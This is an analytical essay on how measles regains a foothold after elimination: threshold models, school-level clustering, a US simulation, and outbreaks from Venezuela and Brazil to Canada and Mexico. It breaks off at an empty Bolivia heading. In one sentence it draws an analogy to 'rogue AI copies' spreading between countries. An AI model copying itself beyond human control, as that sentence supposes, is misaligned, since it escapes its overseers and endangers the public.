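Suppose 85% of children complete the vaccine schedule and it protects 97% of them, leaving about 17.5% of each birth cohort susceptible. With 15 births per 1,000 people a year and 5% of the population susceptible at the start, the susceptible share rises by almost 0.2 percentage points in the first year. If R0 is 15, R starts at 0.75 and reaches 1 after about nine and a half years, when 6.7% of the population is susceptible. For most of that period, imported cases would keep dying out much as before, and a minister could reasonably conclude that 85% coverage was enough.

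The timing depends heavily on both coverage and R0. This table shows how many years the same population would take to reach the threshold, assuming no infections and no extra vaccination campaigns:

| Coverage | R0 = 12 | R0 = 15 | R0 = 18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | Never | 59 | 14 |
| 90% | 38 | 16 | 5 |
| 85% | 21 | 9.5 | 3 |
| 80% | 14 | 7 | 2 |

At an R0 of 15, even 95% coverage is not quite enough in the long run, but it buys almost 60 years.

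Actual coverage in the Americas in 2025 was close to the example, at 88% for the first dose and 85% for the second. IDSA Reporter's *Measles resurgence in the Americas exposes gaps in outbreak response* (2026) reports that an estimated 1.6 million one-year-olds had received no dose and another 400,000 only one. If one dose is 93% effective and two are 97% effective, as Gastañaduy and colleagues state, about 15% of a cohort with this coverage would remain susceptible. Starting with 5% of its population susceptible, the region would cross the threshold for an R0 of 15 in 12 to 13 years.

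People who missed the vaccine stay susceptible as they grow up, so one year of high coverage does not make up for earlier years of low coverage. Daniel Salas-Peraza, who manages PAHO's immunization programme, told a conference that people aged 10 to 29 are important in spreading measles between households and communities. He attributed this partly to past gaps in vaccination. A campaign that reaches only small children would miss this age group.

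In the United States, the share of kindergarten children with both doses fell from 95.2% in the 2019–20 school year to 92.7% in 2023–24. *The 2025 United States Measles Crisis* estimates that this left 280,000 children susceptible, about 7% of a single kindergarten year.

### Why averages hide the danger

All these formulas assume that people mix at random. But unvaccinated people tend to cluster, which can raise R a great deal without changing the national vaccination rate.

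Suppose 5% of a country's people are susceptible and R0 is 15. If the susceptible people are spread evenly, R is 0.75. Now suppose one small community makes up a twentieth of the population, and 40% of its people are susceptible, compared with about 3% everywhere else. The national figure is still 5%. If people have half their contacts within their own group and the other half at random, R rises to about 3.2, and nearly all the spread happens in the small community.

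US data show signs of this. Gastañaduy and colleagues estimated that an unvaccinated patient infected 0.61 unvaccinated people on average and only 0.06 vaccinated people, a ratio of ten to one. With 92% coverage, a 97% effective vaccine and random mixing, the ratio would be about three to one. Clustering is the most likely reason for the difference, although a vaccine more than 97% effective would also raise the ratio.

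*The hidden map of measles risk* (Bento, 2026) describes a study that mapped this clustering in much more detail. Bento and Siyu Chen collected vaccination records from more than 50,000 schools in 45 US states and Washington, DC, going back to 2013. They estimated R for schools, districts and counties, using a model in which children have the most contact with classmates and less with children farther away. The average R for schools passed 1 in 2022–23 and has since reached about 1.2, while the county estimates stayed below 1 throughout.

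Bento illustrates the problem with five schools in one district. Four are large and well vaccinated, and the fifth has 40 pupils and 30% coverage. Reported coverage is 95% for the district and 96.6% for the county. Both figures meet the usual target, but an infected child at the small school would have about 28 unvaccinated classmates.

The researchers then checked seven US outbreaks that began between 2017 and 2026. Their school estimates had placed all seven starting points in the top 10% for risk, while district estimates placed six there and county estimates placed three. This is good evidence that local data help, since seven out of seven would be extremely unlikely by chance. But the top 10% of 50,000 schools is 5,000 schools, so the map is far more useful for deciding where to run catch-up clinics than for predicting where the next outbreak will start. The data also leave out homeschooled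 children, which probably makes the risk look lower than it is.

Gaines County, Texas, where the large 2025 outbreak began, is one of Bento's main examples. Its estimated R was below 1, probably because the estimate covered all ages and most adults were immune. But in Loop, one of its school districts, only 20% of pupils were vaccinated, and kindergarten coverage across the county was also low enough to be worrying. *Modeling the Impact of MMR Vaccination Strategies on Measles Outbreaks in Texas* reports that 82.0% of the county's kindergarten children were vaccinated in 2024–25, compared with 94.3% in the whole state.

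A county can also be at risk because of its neighbours. Some school districts cross county lines, and when Chen and Bento included this in their model, 21 of Minnesota's 87 counties and 26 of Texas's 254 rose above the threshold, though their own vaccination levels would have kept them below it.

The trend can be reversed. California stopped allowing non-medical exemptions from school vaccination in 2016, and Bento reports that its susceptible population then shrank as less-vaccinated age groups left school. Although statewide kindergarten coverage was above 95%, California had 53 measles cases in 2026 by late July, more than twice as many as in all of 2025. Almost all were in people who were unvaccinated or whose vaccination status was unknown.

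### How many people measles needs

A small cluster can have a very high R but not sustain measles for long. In Bento's school of 40 pupils, the virus would run out of susceptible children within a few generations of infection. To last a year, a chain of transmission has to pass from one cluster to another or reach a community large enough to supply new susceptible people.

In 1957, the statistician Maurice Bartlett introduced the idea of a critical community size, the smallest population in which a disease can persist without being brought in again. Studies of islands before vaccination put this size at roughly 250,000 people for measles. In smaller places, an epidemic infected so many people that the virus died out before enough children were born to keep it spreading.

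Vaccination raises this number because fewer newborns become susceptible. As a rough guide, if only 17.5% of newborns stay susceptible, it takes about 1.4 million people to produce as many new susceptible children as 250,000 did before the vaccine. At 95% coverage, it takes about 3.2 million. This may partly explain why Caribbean countries were the first in the Americas to reach zero cases. It offers little protection to Brazil, Mexico or the United States, where tens or hundreds of millions of people are in regular contact.

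In a large country, an outbreak just above the threshold can easily last longer than the 12-month limit. If R is 1.2, a chain that starts with one case and doesn't die out typically takes about a year to reach 100 new cases every two weeks. If nobody intervened and the population mixed randomly, it would eventually infect about 31% of susceptible people. R would then fall to about 0.8, and imported cases would die out again for some years. A government that did nothing would therefore see immunity recover, but only through a large epidemic.

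### A simulation of the United States

*Modeling Reemergence of Vaccine-Eliminated Infectious Diseases Under Declining Vaccination in the US*, by Kiang, Bubar, Maldonado and colleagues (2025) in the medical journal JAMA, is the most prominent attempt to combine these factors for one country. The researchers simulated the populations of the 50 states and Washington, DC, over 25 years, giving each simulated person an age, a state and an immune status. In the model, travellers brought in measles, rubella, polio and diphtheria. They ran the model 2,000 times for each level of vaccination and counted a disease as endemic once its approximate national R had been at or above 1 over a 12-month period.

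For current vaccination, they used average state rates from 2004 to 2023, with a median of 91.6% for measles. They set R0 at 12. At those rates, measles became endemic in 83% of the runs, after an average of 20.9 years. The other diseases were unlikely to return. Small changes in measles vaccination, relative to the current rate, made a huge difference:

| Change in vaccination | Measles cases over 25 years |
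|---|---|
| 10% higher | 2,700 |
| 5% higher | 5,800 |
| No change | 851,300 |
| 10% lower | 11.1 million |
| 25% lower | 26.9 million |
| 50% lower | 51.2 million |

The United States had 10,570 measles cases in the 25 years after elimination, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The U.S. is approaching a dangerous measles precipice, scientists say* (2025).

The threshold formula explains why the results change abruptly. With 91.6% coverage and a 97% effective vaccine, about 11% of each new cohort stays susceptible, which is above the limit of 8.3% for an R0 of 12. Raising coverage by a twentieth, to about 96%, leaves less than 7% susceptible, and measles never became endemic in the model at that coverage. The formula is much less useful for predicting the timing, which depends on how much immunity the population starts with and who mixes with whom.

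Outside experts mostly praised the study. Adam Ratner, a specialist in children's infectious diseases in New York, called it exceptional. Mujeeb Basit of UT Southwestern Medical Center told Medical Brief that the exact numbers mattered less than the trend, in which cases rise faster and faster as vaccination falls. This seems right, since the 95% uncertainty interval for the no-change scenario runs from 381,300 to 1.3 million cases, and that range doesn't account for doubts about the study's assumptions.

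One such assumption is the R0 of 12. In Science Media Centre Spain's *Measles and other preventable infections could return to the US* (2025), the immunologist Marcos López Hoyos calls it conservative and puts the true value at around 20. Most of the estimates by Fu and colleagues were below 12, but they came from poorer countries. A lower R0 would delay the return of measles or prevent it.

AJMC's *Falling Vaccine Coverage Threatens a Surge in Preventable Diseases* (2025) notes that the model did not let infections cross state lines or vaccination rates vary within a state. Both simplifications probably make the return of measles look slower than it would be. The model also leaves out any response to an outbreak, such as people choosing to get vaccinated or health departments running emergency campaigns. The surgeon David Gorski, writing in Science-Based Medicine, considers this the only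 important omission that could make the forecast too pessimistic, and he doubts that the response would be strong enough to change much.

The United States lost its elimination status in November 2026, 19 months after the study appeared and about 19 years before the model's average date. The two dates don't mark quite the same event, because PAHO's commission looks for one chain of transmission that lasts 12 months, while the model's criterion is based on national R. The 3,887 US cases reported by early October 2026 were also far fewer than the average of 34,000 a year in the no-change scenario. But the model leaves out under-vaccinated communities within states, so it could hardly have produced an outbreak like the one that began in Gaines County.

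## Venezuela and Brazil: the first loss and the recovery, 2017 to 2024

In mid-2017, an imported measles virus reached Bolívar, a mining state in southern Venezuela, where far too few people were immune to stop it from spreading. Within two years, Venezuela and Brazil had lost their elimination status because of it. The same virus also reached Colombia, Ecuador and Peru, but those countries kept their elimination status.

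### The outbreak in Venezuela

A mass vaccination campaign ended an earlier measles outbreak in Venezuela in February 2007, according to *Resurgence of Vaccine-Preventable Diseases in Venezuela as a Regional Public Health Threat* (Paniz-Mondolfi, Tami and colleagues, 2019). From 2010, the national immunization programme and local clinics gradually broke down. Second-dose coverage was 52% in the last official figures. In the municipalities of Venezuela's Amazonas state, which borders the Brazilian state of the same name, measles vaccination ranged from about 5% to 67%. Public hospitals had only 30% of the basic drugs for infectious diseases, doctors were leaving the country, and the government published no national disease bulletins after 2016.

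Diphtheria, a bacterial disease that routine vaccination prevents, returned to Venezuela in 2016 after 24 years without a reported case, and it too appeared first in Bolívar. Officials therefore had a warning, about a year before measles arrived, that many people there were missing their vaccines.

The first measles cases appeared around the end of June 2017, most of them in the municipality of Caroní. The virus was genotype D8, from a lineage named after Hulu Langat in Malaysia. Laboratories had found the strain first in Asia and later in Europe (PAHO, 2018). Paniz-Mondolfi and colleagues suggest that illegal mining helped the virus spread. People who had lost their jobs went to work in crowded camps, alongside migrants from neighbouring countries and indigenous people, and could take the virus home. Their explanation is plausible, but the evidence is circumstantial.

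PAHO's *Epidemiological Update* (2020) for January gives the most consistent count of cases:

| Year | Confirmed cases | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 727 | 2 |
| 2018 | 5,779 | 75 or 79 |
| 2019 | 548 | 3 |
| Total | 7,054 | 80 or 84 |

Ropero and colleagues give the same total of 7,054 cases for the outbreak, but they list 5,799 for 2018 and 1,722 for 2019. With the 727 from 2017, those add up to 8,248. The 5,799 looks like a typing error. The 1,722 probably comes from the wrong column, because PAHO gives it as the number of suspected cases in the second half of 2017.

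The number of deaths is harder to establish. PAHO's total of 84 includes 81 for 2017 and 2018, but its breakdown by state for those years adds up to 77. PAHO's *Epidemiological Update* for May 2019 listed 37 deaths in the state of Delta Amacuro, while the later breakdown lists 33, which accounts for the whole gap. Either 33 is an error, or officials removed four deaths and forgot to correct the total. Muro's *A comprehensive approach to achieving reverification of measles elimination in Venezuela, 2019-2023* gives 80 deaths, four fewer than PAHO's total, which fits the second explanation.

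Indigenous people accounted for 541 of the confirmed cases in 2018, or 9%, but for 62 of the deaths, or about four-fifths. Of those who died, 35 were Warao, from the Orinoco delta, and 26 were Sanema, from the southern forests. About 11% of confirmed indigenous patients died, compared with roughly 0.3% of other patients. Some of that difference may be due to undercounting, since health workers in remote areas probably missed many mild cases, but they probably missed deaths as well. Earlier government data showed 53 deaths in the Yanomami municipality of Alto Orinoco alone, while the revised figures include only 27 for all of Amazonas state. Paniz-Mondolfi and colleagues cite reports of about 100 measles-related deaths among indigenous children in a single municipality of Delta Amacuro. The true death toll could easily be twice the official one.

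The Yanomami live on both sides of the border between Venezuela and Brazil. Paniz-Mondolfi and colleagues believe that Venezuelan patients took measles to Yanomami communities in Brazil, and that it then spread back to Yanomami communities in Venezuela. If so, Venezuela reimported the virus a few months after exporting it.

Venezuela's government began mass vaccination against measles in April 2018, nine months after the first cases of the outbreak. By the start of July the virus had circulated for 12 months, which made it endemic. PAHO announced the loss of elimination status on 24 August.

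### Into Roraima and Manaus

About two million people had left Venezuela since 2014. On 14 February 2018, health authorities in Roraima, the Brazilian state next to Bolívar, reported a suspected case of measles in an unvaccinated one-year-old from Venezuela. Laboratory tests later confirmed it.

*Molecular characterisation of the emerging measles virus from Roraima state, Brazil, 2018* (Meneses, Nascimento and colleagues, 2019) reports the whole genome of a virus from the state capital, Boa Vista. The virus belonged to the Hulu Langat lineage, like the one in Venezuela. But the short stretch of gene that laboratories normally compare was identical to samples from 15 countries, so it could not show by itself where the virus had come from. The link with Venezuela depends mainly on who the first patients were and whom they had met.

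Manaus, a city of 2.1 million in Brazil's Amazonas state, had a much larger outbreak. *Measles outbreak* (Elidio, França and colleagues, 2019) describes how it began. The first laboratory-confirmed patient was a woman in her early twenties whose rash appeared on 21 February. Investigators found her only because her one-year-old child fell ill a week later. In January she had met three unvaccinated Venezuelan migrants, one of whom had a high fever and reddened skin soon after arriving. By the time investigators traced the migrants, it was too late to test them.

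That meeting took place at least three weeks before the woman's rash appeared, but a measles rash usually appears about two weeks after exposure. The virus may therefore have reached her through another patient whom nobody noticed. Laboratory confirmation came on 23 March, a month after her rash appeared, and by then the virus had had time for about two more generations of infection.

Cases rose steadily from early May and peaked in the third week of July, when 763 people fell ill. By 3 November, Manaus had 8,070 suspected cases. Officials had confirmed 1,631 cases by then, all in Brazilians.

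### Why Brazil failed to stop it in a year

Brazil had free vaccines, a national reference laboratory and staff who knew what to do. Health workers in Manaus set up a coordination centre in March 2018, traced contacts and offered them vaccination within 72 hours. But immunity in the city had been falling for years. First-dose coverage fell from a reported 105.7% in 2014 to 81.0% in 2017, and second-dose coverage from 95.8% to 67.0%. The figure above 100% shows that these numbers are rough, but the fall is too large to dismiss. If one dose protects 93% of children and two protect 97%, about 22% of the children due for vaccination in 2017 remained susceptible to measles.

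Paniz-Mondolfi and colleagues blame underfunding and local anti-vaccine movements for the decline in vaccination in Brazil. Hardly anyone in Amazonas could have noticed the effect, because the state had no confirmed measles cases from 2001 to 2017.

Vaccination campaigns also missed people aged 15 to 29, who eventually made up about half of all reported cases. In April 2018, a two-week campaign in Manaus reached more than 95% of children aged one to five, according to preliminary data, but from early June the outbreak shifted towards the older group. Most of the unvaccinated patients were in that group. They had grown up when measles was rare or absent, so those who missed the vaccine had usually not had the disease either. They could get a free dose at a clinic, but they had to go and ask for it. The national campaign from August to October was again for small children, and it started after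 the peak in Manaus because the government had wanted more time to plan it and buy supplies.

The outbreak then grew faster than officials could investigate it. They took a median of 37 days to classify a suspected case, and in early November, 74% of the suspected cases in Manaus were still unclassified. Hospitals isolated every suspected patient at first, but they soon ran short of beds and admitted only those with complications. By 21 September, two months after the peak in Manaus, WHO had counted 1,735 confirmed cases in Brazil. The total for 2018 was eventually about 10,350, so the September count made the outbreak look several times smaller than it was.

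The large number of susceptible young adults seems the most important of these explanations. Contact tracing can stop a few chains of transmission, but probably not hundreds at once in a city of two million. A faster diagnosis in February might still have made a big difference, because there were only a handful of patients to trace then.

### The loss in February 2019

Brazil came close to keeping its elimination status. The outbreak began there in early February 2018, and the last cases in Amazonas and Roraima occurred within a few days of the same date in 2019. But in Pará, the next state to the east, the same lineage caused 43 more cases, the last with a rash that began on 20 March, about six weeks, or three generations of infection, past the twelve-month limit.

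Brazil's health ministry said on the same day that it expected to lose the certification, because a new case in Pará proved the virus had been spreading for over a year (CityNews 1130, *Brazil expects to lose measle-free certification*, 2019). Andrus and colleagues date the loss to 5 February. That is probably when the virus had been spreading for 12 months, rather than the date of an official decision, since the ministry was still waiting for one in March.

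This may not have been one unbroken chain. Infected travellers were still arriving from Venezuela in February 2019, and PAHO (2019) reported that some of them were in Pará. A few of the later cases there could have come from these travellers instead of the 2018 outbreak, and the viral lineage would have been the same either way.

### São Paulo was a new importation

Most of Brazil's measles cases in 2019 were not linked to Venezuela. In late February, measles broke out on a cruise ship in São Paulo state. The ship's virus was also genotype D8, but PAHO reported that its genome differed from that of the viruses in Amazonas, Roraima and Pará. Laboratories then found three D8 lineages in Brazil that had not caused the northern outbreak, named after Frankfurt, Delhi and the Indian district of Gir Somnath. By August, only São Paulo, Rio de Janeiro and Bahia had active outbreaks, according to PAHO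 (2019).

The ship may not have started the main outbreak on land. The virus on board resembled the Delhi lineage, but an Argentine who visited São Paulo and Ceará that August caught the Gir Somnath lineage (PAHO, 2019), and so did a traveller who took measles from São Paulo to Colombia. Two travellers are too few to be sure, but they suggest that at least one other imported virus was spreading in Brazil.

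By late November, São Paulo had 12,296 (91%) of the 13,489 cases confirmed in Brazil that year, according to PAHO's December *Epidemiological Update* (2019). People aged 20 to 39 again made up the largest share. PAHO suggests that this helped the virus spread quickly, because people of that age travel to work or study and many live with or care for babies. Babies had by far the highest rate of infection. In São Paulo, about 1 in 120 of those aged 6 to 11 months had confirmed measles.

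Published totals for Brazil vary a good deal:

| Period | Confirmed cases | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 10,346 or 10,351 | The figures for individual states add up to 10,351 |
| 2019 | 13,489, later 18,073, 20,901 and over 21,700 | Totals rose as officials worked through suspected cases |
| 2019 to 2023 | 30,450 | More than the 29,364 given for the whole region |

The rise in the 2019 figure is unsurprising because São Paulo alone still had 15,601 suspected cases under investigation that November. The last row comes from *Sustaining the Elimination of Measles, Rubella and Congenital Rubella Syndrome* (Rey-Benito, Pastor and colleagues, 2024). One of that paper's two totals must be wrong.

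Brazil therefore lost its elimination status because of one measles virus, then had a larger epidemic caused by others. Even if health workers had stopped the chain of transmission in Pará six weeks earlier, the country would still have had to contain the São Paulo outbreak within a year to keep its status. Measles was still spreading in 2020, with 338 confirmed cases in the first eight weeks, according to PAHO's February *Epidemiological Update* (2020).

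### Colombia, Ecuador and Peru

The number of infected arrivals does not seem to have decided how badly each country fared. Paniz-Mondolfi and colleagues put the number of Venezuelan migrants at over 820,000 in Colombia, over 450,000 in Ecuador and over 57,000 in Brazil. Yet Colombia had 208 measles cases in 2018, compared with more than 10,000 in Brazil. Ecuador had 19 by late September, and Peru had 42 in the whole year. Colombia, Ecuador, Peru, Chile and Argentina all found the Hulu Langat lineage and kept their elimination status.

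The contrast also appears within Brazil. Most of the migrants entered through Roraima, which had 361 cases in 2018, 61% of them in Venezuelans. Amazonas had 9,803 cases, mostly in Manaus, hundreds of kilometres from the border. Its rate per person was more than four times Roraima's.

Colombia's first patient developed a rash on 8 March 2018, a few weeks after Brazil's. Seventeen of the country's first 26 cases were imported from Venezuela, PAHO (2018) reported in June. According to PAHO's *Colombia*, a summary prepared for the commission, no Colombian citizen is known to have caught measles until 27 July, in Cartagena. In Manaus, by contrast, the first confirmed patient was Brazilian.

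By the end of 2019, Colombia had confirmed 450 cases. Investigators grouped 346 of them into 65 chains of transmission and found that the other 104 patients had infected nobody. If each chain began with one imported case and every isolated case was imported, then 169 cases (38%) were imported, which implies an R of about 0.62.

The number of failed introductions is a stronger sign that R was below 1. If R had been 1.2 and superspreading had been as common as in the United States, each introduction would have had about a 7% chance of starting a large outbreak. The chance that all 169 would fail to start one would have been roughly one in 200,000. Luck alone therefore doesn't explain Colombia's result, unless investigators wrongly split long chains of transmission into short ones.

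Such mistakes are a real risk. Colombia confirmed new cases over about 21 months and kept its elimination status only because they belonged to separate short chains of transmission. In the first year it investigated 8,110 suspected cases and confirmed 258, or about 31 investigations for each confirmed case. Brazil had fewer than two suspected cases for each confirmed one in 2018, partly because its outbreak was so large, but Colombia's ratio still suggests a thorough search.

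Luck could explain more of the outcome in Ecuador. Paniz-Mondolfi and colleagues report 13 confirmed importations there, and even with an R of 1.2, there was a 39% chance that none of them would lead to sustained transmission. Peru is even weaker evidence, because by October 2018 only two of its cases were known to have come from Venezuela.

### What explains the difference

Rey-Benito and colleagues cite Colombia as an example of good vaccination coverage, surveillance and quick responses. All but one of them worked at PAHO, and they chose the country because it had succeeded. Their main evidence on coverage is a campaign that reached 7.2 million children in 2021 and 2022, too late to affect the outbreak. They also praise a plan to vaccinate incoming migrants, but Brazil also offered vaccines at shelters and border posts in April 2018. By then the virus was already spreading in Manaus, where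 none of the confirmed cases were migrants.

The evidence that speed mattered is somewhat better. Most of Colombia's chains of transmission ended after a few cases, which is consistent with quick isolation and vaccination of contacts. High immunity would also keep chains short, and most likely both contributed. Small outbreaks are also much easier to investigate quickly, so Colombia's speed may have been partly a result of its small outbreaks rather than their cause.

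Venezuela and Manaus both had low vaccination coverage, and both lost control of the virus. That fits the theory of the immunity threshold, and low coverage was very likely a major cause. But nobody can say how much each factor contributed, because there are so few countries to compare and they differed in immunity, surveillance and migration. The safest conclusion is that conditions in the receiving country mattered far more than the number of infected people who arrived.

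By analogy, this suggests that conditions in a country would matter more than the number of rogue AI copies that reach it. Manaus also shows that protection can weaken unnoticed.

### How Venezuela recovered

Venezuela began a vaccination campaign in the nine worst-affected states in April 2018 and later extended it to all 24. By May 2019, health workers had vaccinated 8.9 million children aged six months to 15 years. Confirmed cases fell by 91% between 2018 and 2019, according to PAHO's *Measles outbreak in Venezuela is under control* (2020). The last patient developed a rash on 11 August 2019 in Zulia, on the Colombian border. The outbreak had lasted 111 weeks.

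Vaccination very probably ended Venezuela's outbreak. Infection also leaves people immune, but even if Venezuela had the global ratio of about 45 infections per reported case, only some 320,000 people would have gained immunity that way. The vaccination campaign reached almost 30 times as many children. Many of them were already immune, but the number newly protected was probably still much larger than the number who caught measles.

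Venezuela did this while its economy and health services were still in crisis. It had outside help with money, vaccines and planning, and giving that help made economic sense for its neighbours too. The result suggests that a country can clear measles without first repairing its whole health system, as long as someone organises and pays for a mass campaign. Keeping measles out for decades would also require routine vaccination.

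The commission re-verified Venezuela in November 2023, more than four years after the last case. A long wait was sensible because Venezuela's surveillance had been so weak.

### How Brazil recovered

Brazil's last endemic measles case was on 5 June 2022, according to PAHO's *Fourth annual meeting of the Measles and Rubella Elimination*. *Brazil regains measles elimination certificate* (Laboissière, 2024) reports that it occurred in the northern state of Amapá. By then the country had been without elimination status for more than three years.

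PAHO (2024) credits Brazil's recovery to better planning of local vaccination, trained rapid response teams and molecular testing in more laboratories. The added testing addressed one of the clearest failures of 2018, when Manaus had to send its samples to Rio de Janeiro. Coverage with the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine rose from 81% in 2022 to 87% in 2023. Most of that increase came after the last endemic case, so it may help explain why measles did not return, but not why it stopped spreading.

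The COVID-19 pandemic may have helped the recovery. From March 2020, people travelled and met less, which would have reduced both importations and R. Rey-Benito and colleagues think distancing might explain the fall in measles cases that year in countries with active outbreaks. The pandemic cannot have ended the Venezuelan outbreak, which had stopped seven months earlier, but it may have protected Venezuela from new importations.

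The case is stronger for Brazil, but incomplete. The epidemic in São Paulo had already peaked before the pandemic, and measles persisted in the country for more than two years despite the restrictions. The pandemic also weakened vaccination and surveillance. Across the Americas, second-dose coverage fell from 75% in 2019 to 65% in 2020, leaving more children susceptible. Reports of suspected measles fell from 14.1 per 100,000 people in 2019 to 1.4 in 2021, below PAHO's minimum of 2, so some of the apparent decline in measles must have been due to weaker surveillance.

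A better test came after travel had resumed. The region confirmed only 72 cases in 2023, the fewest on record, even though reports of suspected cases had recovered to 2.3 per 100,000. PAHO says that Brazil's imported cases after 2022 infected nobody else. The strength of this evidence depends on the number of imported cases. If each patient had infected 1.2 others on average (R = 1.2), about 63% would still have infected nobody, and there would have been a 10% chance of five such cases in a row. Brazil's rapid response had probably improved, but a few imported cases that didn't spread would not show that the country was safe.

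Pandemic restrictions most likely sped up the elimination of measles in Brazil, and vaccination and faster responses completed it. Their separate contributions are hard to estimate more precisely because all three changed within the same few years.

On 12 November 2024, PAHO announced that Brazil had regained its measles elimination status, and the region of the Americas therefore regained its own. Brazil's vaccination coverage was still eight percentage points below the 95% target. On 10 November 2025, PAHO announced that the region had lost its status again.

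## Later losses in Europe, Canada, the United States, Mexico and Bolivia

A country can lose measles elimination even when its government and health system are working. Measles returned to Venezuela while the country's health system was breaking down, but the countries that have lost elimination since then include Austria, Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States, which are all rich and have good hospitals and laboratories.

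### Asia and Europe

WHO verified measles elimination in Mongolia in 2014. An outbreak that began there the next year infected tens of thousands of people, many of them young adults, and made the virus endemic again. Cambodia, where WHO verified elimination in 2015, later lost its status too.

In August 2019, the commission that judges elimination for WHO's European Region concluded that measles had become endemic again in Albania, Czechia, Greece and the United Kingdom during 2018. WHO counted 2,193 cases in Greece that year, 1,466 in Albania, 953 in the United Kingdom and 217 in Czechia.

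The United Kingdom regained its measles elimination status in 2021 and then lost it again. It has a free national health service, but only about 87% of five-year-olds in England had received both vaccine doses at the time of the first loss. Coverage did not improve afterward, so the COVID-19 pandemic was probably a major reason the country regained its status. By 2024 coverage had fallen to about 84%. England confirmed 2,911 measles cases that year, the most since 2012, with large outbreaks in Birmingham and London.

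In January 2026, the WHO Regional Office for Europe announced that, based on 2024 data, Armenia, Austria, Azerbaijan, Spain, the United Kingdom and Uzbekistan had lost measles elimination status. The six countries have little in common when it comes to income, politics or how they pay for health care.

### Canada

On 16 October 2024, a traveller infected with measles flew from the Philippines to New Brunswick, on Canada's Atlantic coast, with stops in Vancouver and Toronto. *Ontario measles outbreak traced to Mennonite gathering in New Brunswick* (Antonacci, 2025) describes how the virus spread from there. Ontario's chief medical officer, Kieran Moore, wrote to the province's health units that people had been exposed at a large gathering that autumn, with guests from Mennonite communities. Mennonites are a Protestant group whose more conservative branches live in close-knit farming communities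 in several countries of the Americas. Guests took the virus home to southwestern Ontario. Cases then appeared in Manitoba after Mennonites from there visited relatives in Ontario.

The outbreak in New Brunswick stayed fairly small. CTV News' *New Brunswick measles outbreak now reporting 44 cases, mostly teens and children* reported that all 44 cases were linked to the first one and that none of the patients had been immunized. But the virus had probably left the province before health workers could do much about it. Anyone infected at the gathering would have felt well on the journey home. The Government of Canada's *Measles & Rubella Weekly Monitoring Report* (2024) lists 11 new cases in New Brunswick and already six in Ontario for the week ending 2 November. That week ended 17 days after the traveller landed, enough time for about one generation of infection.

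By late March 2025, two health units in southwestern Ontario together had 334 cases, almost three-quarters of the province's total. Nearly all of Ontario's patients were unvaccinated. Moore attributed the pattern to under-immunization combined with exposure, and added that measles could spread in any unvaccinated population. Religious doctrine seems a poor explanation. During the pandemic, leaders of Mennonite Church Canada told members that nothing in the Bible or church teaching justified a religious exemption from the COVID-19 vaccine. However, the Old Colony Mennonites, whose church and schools were on the list of measles exposure sites, belong to a separate denomination.

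Ontario had more than 2,000 cases and declared its outbreak over in October 2025, according to CKOM's *Canada has lost its measles elimination status after more than 25 years* (2025). Officials usually wait several weeks after the last case before declaring an outbreak over, so Ontario's part of the chain probably lasted less than 12 months. But in Alberta, the same strain had infected almost 2,000 people and was still spreading. Canada's loss therefore resembles Brazil's, where the virus was under control in the places first affected but survived in another state long enough to end the country's elimination status.

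The commission met in Mexico City from 4 to 7 November 2025 and concluded that measles had become endemic in Canada. PAHO announced the decision on 10 November, and the Americas lost their regional status as a result. Every other country in the region kept its own status for the time being. Canada had confirmed 5,162 cases that year, compared with 1,681 in the United States, according to CIDRAP's *Canada loses measles elimination status after record year of outbreaks* (2025). Canada's rate per person was about 25 times as high. Two babies in Canada who were infected before birth had died.

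Dawn Bowdish, a professor of medicine at McMaster University, told CIDRAP that access to vaccines is more often the problem than misinformation, which people want to blame. She pointed to a shortage of family doctors, differences between provinces, and cuts to public health funding and to outreach in religious and rural communities. Her explanation is plausible and fits Moore's account, but it is one expert's judgment. It would take a survey of unvaccinated families to find out how many had refused the vaccine and how many had never been offered it at a convenient time and place.

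*Epidemiological review on the resurgence of measles outbreaks in Canada* counts 80 outbreaks since the country eliminated measles in 1998. Most began with an imported case and spread in under-vaccinated communities. For 26 years, every chain of transmission ended soon enough for Canada to keep its elimination status.

Measles continued to spread in Canada into 2026. PAHO's *Measles in the Americas Region* (2026) gives 1,107 confirmed and probable cases there by mid-July, 677 of them in Manitoba. Weekly cases peaked at 90 in early February and then declined. In November, PAHO announced that Canada had broken the chain of transmission, although it had reported in August that four of the five newest cases had no known source.

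### From Texas to Chihuahua

The outbreak in Gaines County, Texas, began in January 2025, and investigators have not identified the traveller who brought the virus there. Health officials in West Texas blamed the spread on low vaccination rates in the local Mennonite communities. Texas recorded 762 cases and 99 hospitalizations between January and August, and two unvaccinated children died, according to New Kerala's *Measles Surges Across Americas, Threatening Hard-Won Elimination Status* (2026).

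State health officials traced the outbreak in the Mexican state of Chihuahua to an eight-year-old Mennonite boy who had visited relatives in Seminole, the main town of Gaines County. Measles then spread from the Mennonite colonies to farm workers and indigenous communities. PAHO's *Measles in the Americas Region* (2025) reported 4,553 confirmed cases and 19 deaths in Mexico by mid-September 2025. By early November, the country had 23 deaths. In August 2025, PAHO said that indigenous patients in Mexico were about 20 times as likely to die as other patients. Indigenous people in Venezuela had also died at a far higher rate than other patients.

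Investigators have documented only parts of a possible chain of transmission from New Brunswick through Ontario and Texas to Chihuahua and beyond. Travel histories connect New Brunswick with Ontario, Ontario with Manitoba, and Texas with Chihuahua, but nobody has identified a person who carried measles from Canada to Texas. PAHO reported in August 2025 that one strain had turned up in Mennonite communities in eight countries. This makes a common origin likely, but investigators cannot tell from a shared strain who infected whom or in which direction the virus travelled.

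The Mennonite connection also explains less of the spread over time. In 2026, the centre of Mexico's outbreak moved to Jalisco, the state around Guadalajara, which had 6,603 of the country's 12,255 cases by mid-July. The pattern of cases doesn't fit an outbreak confined to a few religious communities. Cases occurred in 31 states, and adults aged 30 to 34 accounted for 11.8% of them, almost the same share as children aged one to four.

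In Mexico, three of Jalisco's 6,603 measles patients died, compared with six of 313 in Zacatecas. Patients in Zacatecas may have been poorer or farther from a hospital, but health workers there probably also missed many mild cases. Of the 17 people in Mexico who had died by mid-July, 13 were unvaccinated. The other four had received one dose in the ten days before their rash appeared, so they had probably caught measles before the vaccination or soon after it.

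Mass vaccination then brought the outbreak down. Mexico recorded more than 1,314 cases in one week of February 2026, but a deputy health minister counted only 14 active cases in November, according to La Nación's *Alerta por sarampión* (2026). A PAHO model had already estimated R at 0.62 in August. Mexico lost its elimination status while its outbreak was dying out, because the chain of transmission had passed the 12-month limit long before.

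### Bolivia

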